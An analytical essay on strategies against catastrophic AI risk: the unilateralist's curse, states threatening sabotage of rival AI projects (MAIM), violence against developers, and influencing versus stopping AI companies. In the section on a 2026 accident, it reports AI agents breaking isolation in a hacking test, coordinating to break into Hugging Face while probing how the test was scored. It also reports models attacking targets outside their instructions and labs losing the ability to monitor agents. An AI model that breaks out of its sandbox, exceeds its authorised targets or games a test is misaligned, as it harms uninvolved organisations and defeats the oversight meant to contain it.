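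Suppose ten groups independently consider attacking a project that nobody should attack, and each has a 5% chance of deciding to do it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance of at least one attack. A rule that no group acts until a second has independently reached the same conclusion would greatly reduce that risk.

| Groups | Chance of a wrongful attack if one group can act alone | Chance if two must agree |
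| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

The rule would rarely prevent a justified attack. If each of the ten groups had a 50% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least two would do so about 99% of the time.

The figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. But people who worry about AI often read the same essays and know one another, so they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the ten groups always reach the same judgment and the risk of a wrongful attack falls to 5%, but then a second group's agreement provides no check on the first.

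Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a group in this position talk to the others, defer to a joint decision, or at least treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. If nine careful groups have looked at the same project and left it alone, the tenth should suspect that it has made a mistake. This is a problem for anyone planning a secret attack, because secrecy keeps them from hearing objections that might change their minds.

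The unilateralist's curse applies to building AI as well. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly believing that a deadly system is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will switch it on. Supporters of force can fairly say that the developers are already acting unilaterally. That is a good reason to require outside approval before anyone launches a dangerous system, but a vigilante who attacks on his own judgement makes the same kind of mistake as the developer.

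### States that threaten sabotage

States can claim a right to use force that companies and campaigners can't, but the traditional test is strict. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The danger from an AI project that takes years might not meet this test until an attack could no longer prevent it.

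*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states make their threats much earlier. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, everyone may die. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that gets close, and they think a government that expects sabotage will hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

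They think something like this will happen anyway and want governments to make it safer. Under their proposal, states would start with limited, covert interference and use open attacks only as a last resort, giving the other side several chances to back down. States would also discuss which projects they consider intolerable and let each other inspect their data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe sabotaging a rival AI project as self-defence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the act of aggression and that the threat of sabotage only maintains a balance of power. But a government that races because it fears its rival will also say that it is defending itself. Each side would then regard the other's defence as an attack, and calling sabotage self-defence wouldn't settle who was right.

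States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did, and Iran rebuilt what it lost. If the United States or China sabotaged the other's AI projects, it would also be attacking an equal, and China could retaliate against the United States more severely than Iran or North Korea could.

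### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares the idea with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and points out these main differences.

| | Nuclear attack | Race to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What would trigger a response** | A launch, which nobody could mistake | Gradual progress, with no obvious line |
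| **Whether the other side can see it** | Yes, in time to respond | Only partly |
| **Whether it knows who attacked** | Yes | Perhaps not, if AI systems carry out the attack |
| **Whether the response would work** | Almost certainly | Unclear, since a developer can rebuild or move its work |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This reply removes some of the objections but strengthens another, because MAIM involves striking first. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

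### Seeing the danger in time

A state can only threaten a rival project if it knows how close that project is to success. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can follow a rival's chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less equipment than they expected.

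A state that can't see clearly what a rival is building could attack for no reason or fail to act at all. Arnold gives an example in which China stockpiles advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and American analysts conclude that it is about to build superintelligence. If each government knows that the other might strike on this sort of evidence, each has a reason to strike first. Better spying would help, but a spy who can tell how far a project has got can probably steal its methods too, so the target has good reason to keep spies out.

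Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since governments will spy on each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends. But a false alarm does more harm when a government's policy is to respond with sabotage.

Their other answer is that governments could use inspections and devices that report where chips are. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), argues that this is circular. The original proposal relied on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs to see inside a rival's projects before it can make a precise threat. MIRI suggests that the state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, which the target would see as blackmail.

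### Where is the line?

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and his co-author expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could react and leaves very little room for error.

Developers can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. If Claude's share of Anthropic's new code keeps rising, to 90% and then 95%, while people set fewer of the goals, a foreign government may never be able to identify a day when research became fully automated. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a government can't easily ban one and allow the other.

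Hendrycks and Khoja say that a limit doesn't have to be exact to deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Laws that require people to be "reasonable" also work without precise limits. This is a good argument about attacks that a state can easily avoid making, but it is weaker for AI, because companies improve their models every few months for commercial reasons and would keep moving towards a vague limit without intending to test it.

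MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips, but the ban would cover a lot of harmless and useful AI, so governments would have to want it much more than they do now.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

A threat deters only if the target would lose more by racing than by holding back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try.

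The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if the state would lose enough when sabotage succeeds. Let V be the value of winning, q the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C what the state would then lose beyond the project itself. Compared with holding back, racing gains the state (1 − q)V − qC on average. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the state is better off racing unless C is more than a quarter of V. Wasted data centres cost many billions of dollars, but a government that expected to dominate the world by winning would hardly value them at a quarter of V.

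Sabotage may also work less than 80% of the time. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises its essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. To stop a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten things other than the project, which would bring it much closer to war.

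V is smaller for a government that expects to lose control of its superintelligence. If it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of surviving if it builds one, even a modest threat may be enough to deter it. Deterrence therefore works best on governments that already fear AI, which are also the governments most likely to sign a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help without stopping a project altogether. This is a more modest and more believable claim than deterrence. A developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may avoid the riskiest methods if rivals have threatened those. A government that ignores every warning also reveals its intentions.

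### The risk of war

Sabotage could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather let the United States win the race than run that risk. In that case, their threats of sabotage would be bluffs, and the United States might guess that they were.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security might make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of open attack, which it considers dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want AI developers to remain fairly easy to sabotage. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policies that follow from the theory include avoiding the very highest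 level of security and building data centres far from towns. But weak security would also help thieves, and perhaps an AI trying to escape.

Delaney reviews the arguments and gives rough odds for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI. He puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power at 70%. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%, so the result is best read as "possible but not likely".

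Whether anyone should want this outcome depends on how much a slowdown would help. Suppose developers have a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and a 50% chance if threats slow everyone down. Threats are then worth making if they have less than a 60% chance of causing a war nobody survives. If the chances of safety are instead 60% in a race and 70% with a slowdown, the risk of such a war has to be below about 14%. People who are fairly optimistic about AI safety should therefore be much more reluctant to endorse sabotage.

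Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level with each other, and make their societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The idea is that a country doesn't have to panic about a rival's coming breakthrough if it can survive it.

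If AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, this approach is much less dangerous than threatening to strike. It offers little protection if one country suddenly pulls far ahead or if a superintelligence escapes control, since nobody knows how to make a society resilient against that. Hendrycks and Khoja also object that a race between secret, heavily protected projects would invite panic. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will advance through sudden breakthroughs, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated.

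### An accident that looked like an attack

Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state should punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks it. In July 2026, something close to this happened to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it found out only on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own AI agents. That was a week after the break-in ended, even though OpenAI had all its own records.

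METR's investigation, also published in August, found that OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Suppose the victim had been a leading Chinese developer. It would have seen hundreds of intruders working together and perhaps traced them to an American company that says it is building superintelligence. A week later, the company would have explained that nobody ordered the attack and that the agents were curious about a test. The explanation would have been true, but a Chinese official could reasonably have doubted it.

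Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an act of sabotage, because a developer that fears sabotage will hold back no matter who is responsible. That may be true of the developer, but the victim's government still has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and a wrong guess could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Even if the government correctly identified whose agents carried out the sabotage, it still wouldn't know whether anyone had ordered it.

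Hugging Face was not the only victim. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Next Web reported that in simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

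If such accidents become common, a government that treats every break-in as an attack will usually be wrong, but accepting every excuse would let real saboteurs pass off their attacks as accidents. The hotline between the United States and China could help a little, because a company is easier to believe if it reports its own accident before the victim discovers it. OpenAI couldn't have done that in July because it didn't know about the accident.

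### Threats and violence against developers

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt.

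These acts do not come close to meeting the conditions for self-defence. OpenAI has thousands of employees and several close competitors, so frightening or even killing one executive would not make superintelligence less likely. The company began releasing Astra, its most capable model, less than five months after the attack on Altman's home. Such attacks are more likely to lead to tighter security and less trust, since frightened researchers have less reason to meet their critics or listen to them.

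Stop AI and another campaign group, PauseAI, both condemned violence after the 2025 threat. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and according to Transformer the vast majority of AI activists reject violence. Some activists have gone on hunger strike, which puts only the protester at risk. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 because he thought one-day protests were too easy to ignore.

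However, a campaign group can't control everyone who shares its beliefs. If it tells people that a company is about to kill their families, some may conclude on their own that violence is justified. To reduce this risk without hiding its beliefs, the group can explain both the danger and why an attack wouldn't remove it.

Evidence from other movements on how radical tactics affect public support is mixed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that a radical wing can draw attention to a cause and help everyone in it, but that violence can make a whole movement look tainted. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, which is disruptive but isn't an attack on people. The public disliked its tactics, but Rogers's group credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue.

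Violence seems to have harmed the cause it was meant to serve in at least one important case. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests were followed by more votes for the Democrats, the party more sympathetic to civil rights, while violence by protesters pushed white voters towards the Republicans.

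AI campaigners may have even more to lose, because much of the public already leans towards their view. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 survey, 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A violent attack isn't needed to frighten these people into that view, and it could make them less willing to be seen on the same side as the attacker.

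## Is it better to influence developers or to stop them?

People who fear advanced AI but reject violence disagree about how to treat the companies that build it. Some try to influence developers by working for them, giving them safety methods they can use and staying on good terms. Others try to stop developers by campaigning in public, refusing to work for them and pressing for laws and treaties. Yudkowsky once hoped to convert other projects but now wants to stop them all.

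### The case for influence

Readers often asked the blogger Scott Alexander why people who think AI could end the world don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked them to imagine a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety already worked like that, since people worried about the dangers of AI had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many safety researchers worked at those companies.

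Alexander thought a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those whose leaders and staff listen to safety researchers. If those companies slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook (now Meta), whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction "irresponsible". Alexander asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He made up the dates and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer, because researchers could learn so much in that time.

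He also thought hostility would end a useful alliance. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most future safety researchers were still students or academics who liked AI research, and hostility might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also accept temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results.

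Alexander did not object in principle to slowing AI by law. He would have put up with rules that let only three big companies work on human-level AI, as long as they had to do it slowly and carefully. But he opposed turning against the companies that were easiest to persuade.

### The case for stopping

Katja Grace replied to Alexander a few months later in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI down, and her main complaint was that people had dismissed the idea without much thought. They had called it unrealistic to try to get many people to hold back, after spending a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence.

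She pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. Governments and scientists have restrained human cloning, nuclear power and genetically modified food. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. These examples show that a technology's economic value doesn't guarantee that anyone will develop it. But they don't show that AI would be as easy to restrain, because no industry was spending nearly as much on human cloning as companies now spend on AI.

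Grace also denied that asking for caution would betray AI researchers, since they don't want to die either. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5% to 10%. If companies would punish safety advocates for asking them to slow down, she thought advocates should call this a risk of punishment rather than call their own request disloyal. She added that many people outside the AI safety community also have a stake in the outcome and have no friendships with the companies to lose.

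Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, making one developer somewhat more careful would achieve little. They propose a treaty that would require international monitoring of anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. PauseAI also campaigns for an international pause, and its American branch welcomes people with other worries about AI as long as they support its proposals.

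### Can a careless developer use safety methods?

Influence works only if researchers have methods that developers can use. In 2013, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could give such methods to a careless project at a late stage. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records his discussion with several people, including the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

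Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to some project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its AI safe. He thought its builders would need to have been very careful from the beginning. A safe design could include parts made by ordinary methods, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a complete system built without it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from software that only has to solve a problem with as little effort as possible.

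Steinhardt described a "sliding scale" between safety research and outreach. The more safety research people do, he said, the later a developer can add the results. Building in safety from the start takes the least research but the most outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developer before the work begins.

If Yudkowsky was right, published safety methods won't make a careless project safe, and the only way to prevent a disaster is to stop the project or persuade its developers very early. Steinhardt's view implies that researchers can help even developers who ignore them for years.

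Experience with today's models mostly supports Steinhardt's view. Developers usually train a model first and shape its behaviour afterwards. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, partly for safety reasons. Nearly every leading developer has since used this method or something similar, including some that take little interest in the risk of extinction.

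But they adopted it because it made their models more useful, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in more money and competition. Yudkowsky was also talking about an AI capable of destroying the world. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that developers' methods aren't fully reliable even on much weaker systems.

Whether racing makes sense can depend on how much a rival benefits from your safety work. In one of Grace's models, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a rival puts all its effort into speed but gets half the benefit of any safety work you do. Your best choice is to spend everything on safety, even though you give up any chance of winning, because making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. This argument fails if the rival can't use your work at all.

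### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have a 25% chance of being first to build superintelligence, and each has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is. If influencing one developer cuts its risk from 20% to 10%, the overall risk falls by 2.5 percentage points, because that developer has a 25% chance of being first. A worldwide halt would remove the whole 20-point risk, so a campaign for a halt would achieve the same reduction on average if it had a 12.5% chance of success.

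The insiders may also speed up the work, because safety researchers improve products, reassure customers and help the company recruit. If this adds one point to the overall risk, influence gains only 1.5 points, and the campaign needs only a 7.5% chance of success. The last three rows of the table each show that case with one further change.

| Assumption | Gain from influence | Risk a halt would remove | Chance of success the campaign needs |
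| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 2.5 points | 20 points | 12.5% |
| Insiders speed up the work | 1.5 points | 20 points | 7.5% |
| One rival adopts the same safety methods | 4 points | 20 points | 20% |
| A halt removes only half the risk | 1.5 points | 10 points | 15% |
| Each developer's risk is 90%, and influence cuts one to 80% | 1.5 points | 90 points | 1.7% |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view, and it shows why he would back a campaign that most people consider hopeless. His conclusion requires both that the risk is high and that influence can remove only a small part of it. If influence could halve one developer's 90% risk, the campaign would need about an 11% chance of success, nearly as much as in the first row.

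The table leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone like Max More, who hopes that AI will end deaths from old age, would want a higher chance that a halt prevents a catastrophe before supporting one.

A person choosing a career also has to consider how much one more person would add to an organization. A company with hundreds of safety researchers may gain little from another, while a campaign group with a few dozen active members may gain a lot. A skilled engineer with no talent for politics might still do more good at the company.

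### What insiders have achieved

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had more formal influence over a leading developer than any safety researcher could expect to have. Its duty was to humanity rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but it didn't publicly accuse him of any particular safety failure.

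More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not overcome opposition from the staff and the main investor. If employees acting together can bring back a chief executive, they could probably also force a company to pause, if most of them wanted it to.

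Individual resignations have had smaller effects. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose valuable equity. After journalists revealed these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Jan Leike's resignation that year drew attention to the company's priorities, but OpenAI still disbanded his team.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity. Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI within days of the resignation, but the timing doesn't show that the resignation led to the essay. People who resign can speak more freely, but they no longer see what the company is doing.

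People who stay depend on their employer's trust. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and no details. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

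OpenAI denied this. It accused the three researchers of breaking clear policies on sensitive information, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust but didn't describe it, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

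Whatever happened, other employees now have reason to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. It isn't clear that it has, since Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced at least some form of embedded evaluators.

Insiders in government have won more, though some of their gains didn't last. Transformer credits them with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump cancelled the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law, but Britain's institute is still testing leading models.

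The most serious charge against trying to influence developers is that it helped to create the AI race. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews held with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention. The interviewer didn't choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI took part, so the count shows little more than that people in the field disagree.

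### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 a day later. The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to control the pace of AI development.

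ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says the employees urged the government to slow AI down. Their letter asks for less. It says society may need the option to buy time, but doesn't say when anyone should use it. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

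Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Their signatures are the best evidence that influence has worked. Concern about the pace of AI has reached the people who run the companies, and the letter helped make it respectable for them to discuss a slowdown.

But an executive gives up very little by signing. Endorsing a request for government action doesn't commit a company to anything, and several of the signatories already had the authority to slow their own company's work. Anthropic gave up more with its later six-week delay.

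### What campaigns have achieved

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI developer to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signers, unveiled his AI company xAI that summer.

Street protests have stayed small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes one outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Campaigners planned another protest at Anthropic for 19 November, the day it first sold shares to the public. Some activists are now suing AI companies to make them stop.

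Public opinion looks more promising for the campaigners. In a recent NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI less favorably on balance than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Most people who dislike AI are worried about things like jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

The commentator Anton Leicht therefore opposes a mass movement. He expects it to take up popular causes, such as bans on new data centres, and stop campaigning about the risk of extinction. He also fears that a badly run movement would damage safety advocates' reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what goes into them. McCoy has the better argument if a law is coming soon. Leicht's worry is still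 a good reason to ask for something specific, since a ban in one town may only move the data centre to another town.

State laws have gone further than federal law, but none of these stops the development of more powerful AI:

- **California:** a 2025 law makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise the alarm.
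- **New York:** the RAISE Act, signed the same year, makes similar demands for safety plans and incident reports.
- **Illinois:** a 2025 law bans the use of AI to provide therapy, which is a real prohibition but covers only one use.

Campaigners for a halt can't take much credit for these laws. Many supporters of the California and New York laws wanted safer development, not an end to it. No government has ordered developers to stop training the most powerful models. But the campaign has gained allies, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026.

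Successful movements often take a long time. British campaigners founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, in 1807. They combined pressure on legislators with wide public support, so they are a good model for people who want both. But a campaign that long would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within five years.

### Looking like a bid for power

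Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, warned in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that AI safety advocates look to outsiders as if they are seeking power. He said they raise a lot of money, seek jobs in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns, keep some research secret and try to shape the values of AI systems. Ngo didn't accuse them of being selfish, but outsiders can't tell the difference because a selfish group would do much the same.

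People tend to resist anyone who seems to be gaining power, whatever the stated reason. Ngo listed as examples hostile press coverage, criticism of billionaire donors and the growth of a movement for faster, open development of AI. He expected the fights to get worse as more people realised what control over AI might be worth.

This warning applies to both strategies. A safety advocate who gets a friend onto a company's board gains influence privately. A campaigner for a treaty wants governments to decide who may own large numbers of computer chips, which is a far greater power. But the campaigner at least asks for it in public, where voters can refuse.

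Ngo recommended informing the public, preventing anyone from gaining too much power, and supporting competent officials even if they aren't yet worried about AI. He also advised advocates not to think it was their job to "ensure" that everything goes well, because people who think so try to control everyone who might spoil their plan. This is sound advice for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, but someone who expects nearly certain death will find it much harder to rely on other people to cooperate.

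One later reviewer of the post argued that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid a partisan fight. In the reviewer's view, any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system, so advocates have to choose between keeping AI obscure and letting it become partisan. Staying quiet has left many people not knowing who the safety advocates are or what they want, and it hasn't prevented opposition. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, has reported raising more than $75 million.

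### Do insiders and campaigners help each other?

A movement's radicals can make its moderates look more reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg told participants about movements with a moderate and a radical group. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics. A more extreme aim didn't have the same effect.

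Research on real protests suggests the same. A 2024 study co-written by Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab surveyed people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Insulate Britain said its road blockades had failed, but moderate groups working on home insulation then made progress.

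California may offer a similar example in AI. In 2024 its legislature passed an AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder one. The failed bill probably made the later one look moderate, though Newsom had also asked experts for advice in the meantime.

AI differs from these cases because so many of its moderates work for the companies that the radicals want to stop. Friends of the Earth doesn't depend on oil companies for office space or computer access. A noisy campaign could make AI companies suspicious of their own safety staff, as Alexander feared. So far, campaigning hasn't turned most researchers against safety, since more than a thousand of them signed the July letter after three years of public campaigns.

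In the worked example, suppose insiders reduce the risk by 1.5 points and a campaign has a 5% chance of removing all 20 points. If neither interferes with the other, together they reduce the risk by about 2.4 points on average, more than either would alone. Even if the campaign damages the insiders' influence, it is worth running unless they lose about two thirds of it.

Insiders can also harm the campaign. If their presence makes a company look safer than it is, voters and politicians see less reason to act. This is the complaint about "safetywashing", or using safety work to improve a company's image. If the campaign would have a 10% chance of success without the insiders, they do more harm than good if their presence lowers that chance below about 2.7%. An insider can reduce this danger by publicly supporting binding laws and refusing to call a model safe when it isn't.

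### Will someone worse take over?

The most common objection to stopping a developer is that a less careful one will replace it. In 2022, Yudkowsky thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

In the worked example, a careful developer with a 10% risk competes with three others at 20%, so the overall risk is 17.5%. If only the careful developer stops and the others take over its chance of winning, the risk rises to 20%. Its departure helps only if it makes the other three safe enough that their average risk falls below 17.5%. They might become safer because the race would be less crowded and researchers might have more time.

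Grace thought even a short delay could be worth a lot, because an extra year gives eight billion people more time to do research, change their minds or reach an agreement. She pointed out how fast opinions moved in February 2020, as the coronavirus spread. But the leading American developers are now only a few months apart, so if one company stopped, it would probably delay progress by far less than a year. This is a good reason not to aim a campaign at the most careful company alone.

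The objection has much less force against a rule that binds every developer. The protesters outside Anthropic in March had already allowed for the objection by demanding, among other things, that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does too. Alexander's example of a careless successor has also become less convincing, because Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter and Meta says it has delayed a model over safety concerns.

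A halt in the United States alone would not stop Chinese developers. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, far less than the eight years in Alexander's made-up timeline. Chinese developers might also slow down if they could no longer copy new American models, but nobody knows by how much. Grace suggested that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

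Replacement weakens influence as well. Safety staff at one company don't make its competitors safer, and the precautions they win may make their own company lose its lead. If influence cuts a developer's risk from 20% to 10% but also cuts its chance of being first from 25% to 15%, the reduction in overall risk falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5. Insiders therefore do more good when they promote methods that other companies will copy or rules that they must obey.

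The same reasoning applies to a person who refuses to work for an AI company. The company will usually hire the next-best candidate and lose only the difference in ability between the two. A refusal matters more if the person is exceptional or if many people refuse together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.
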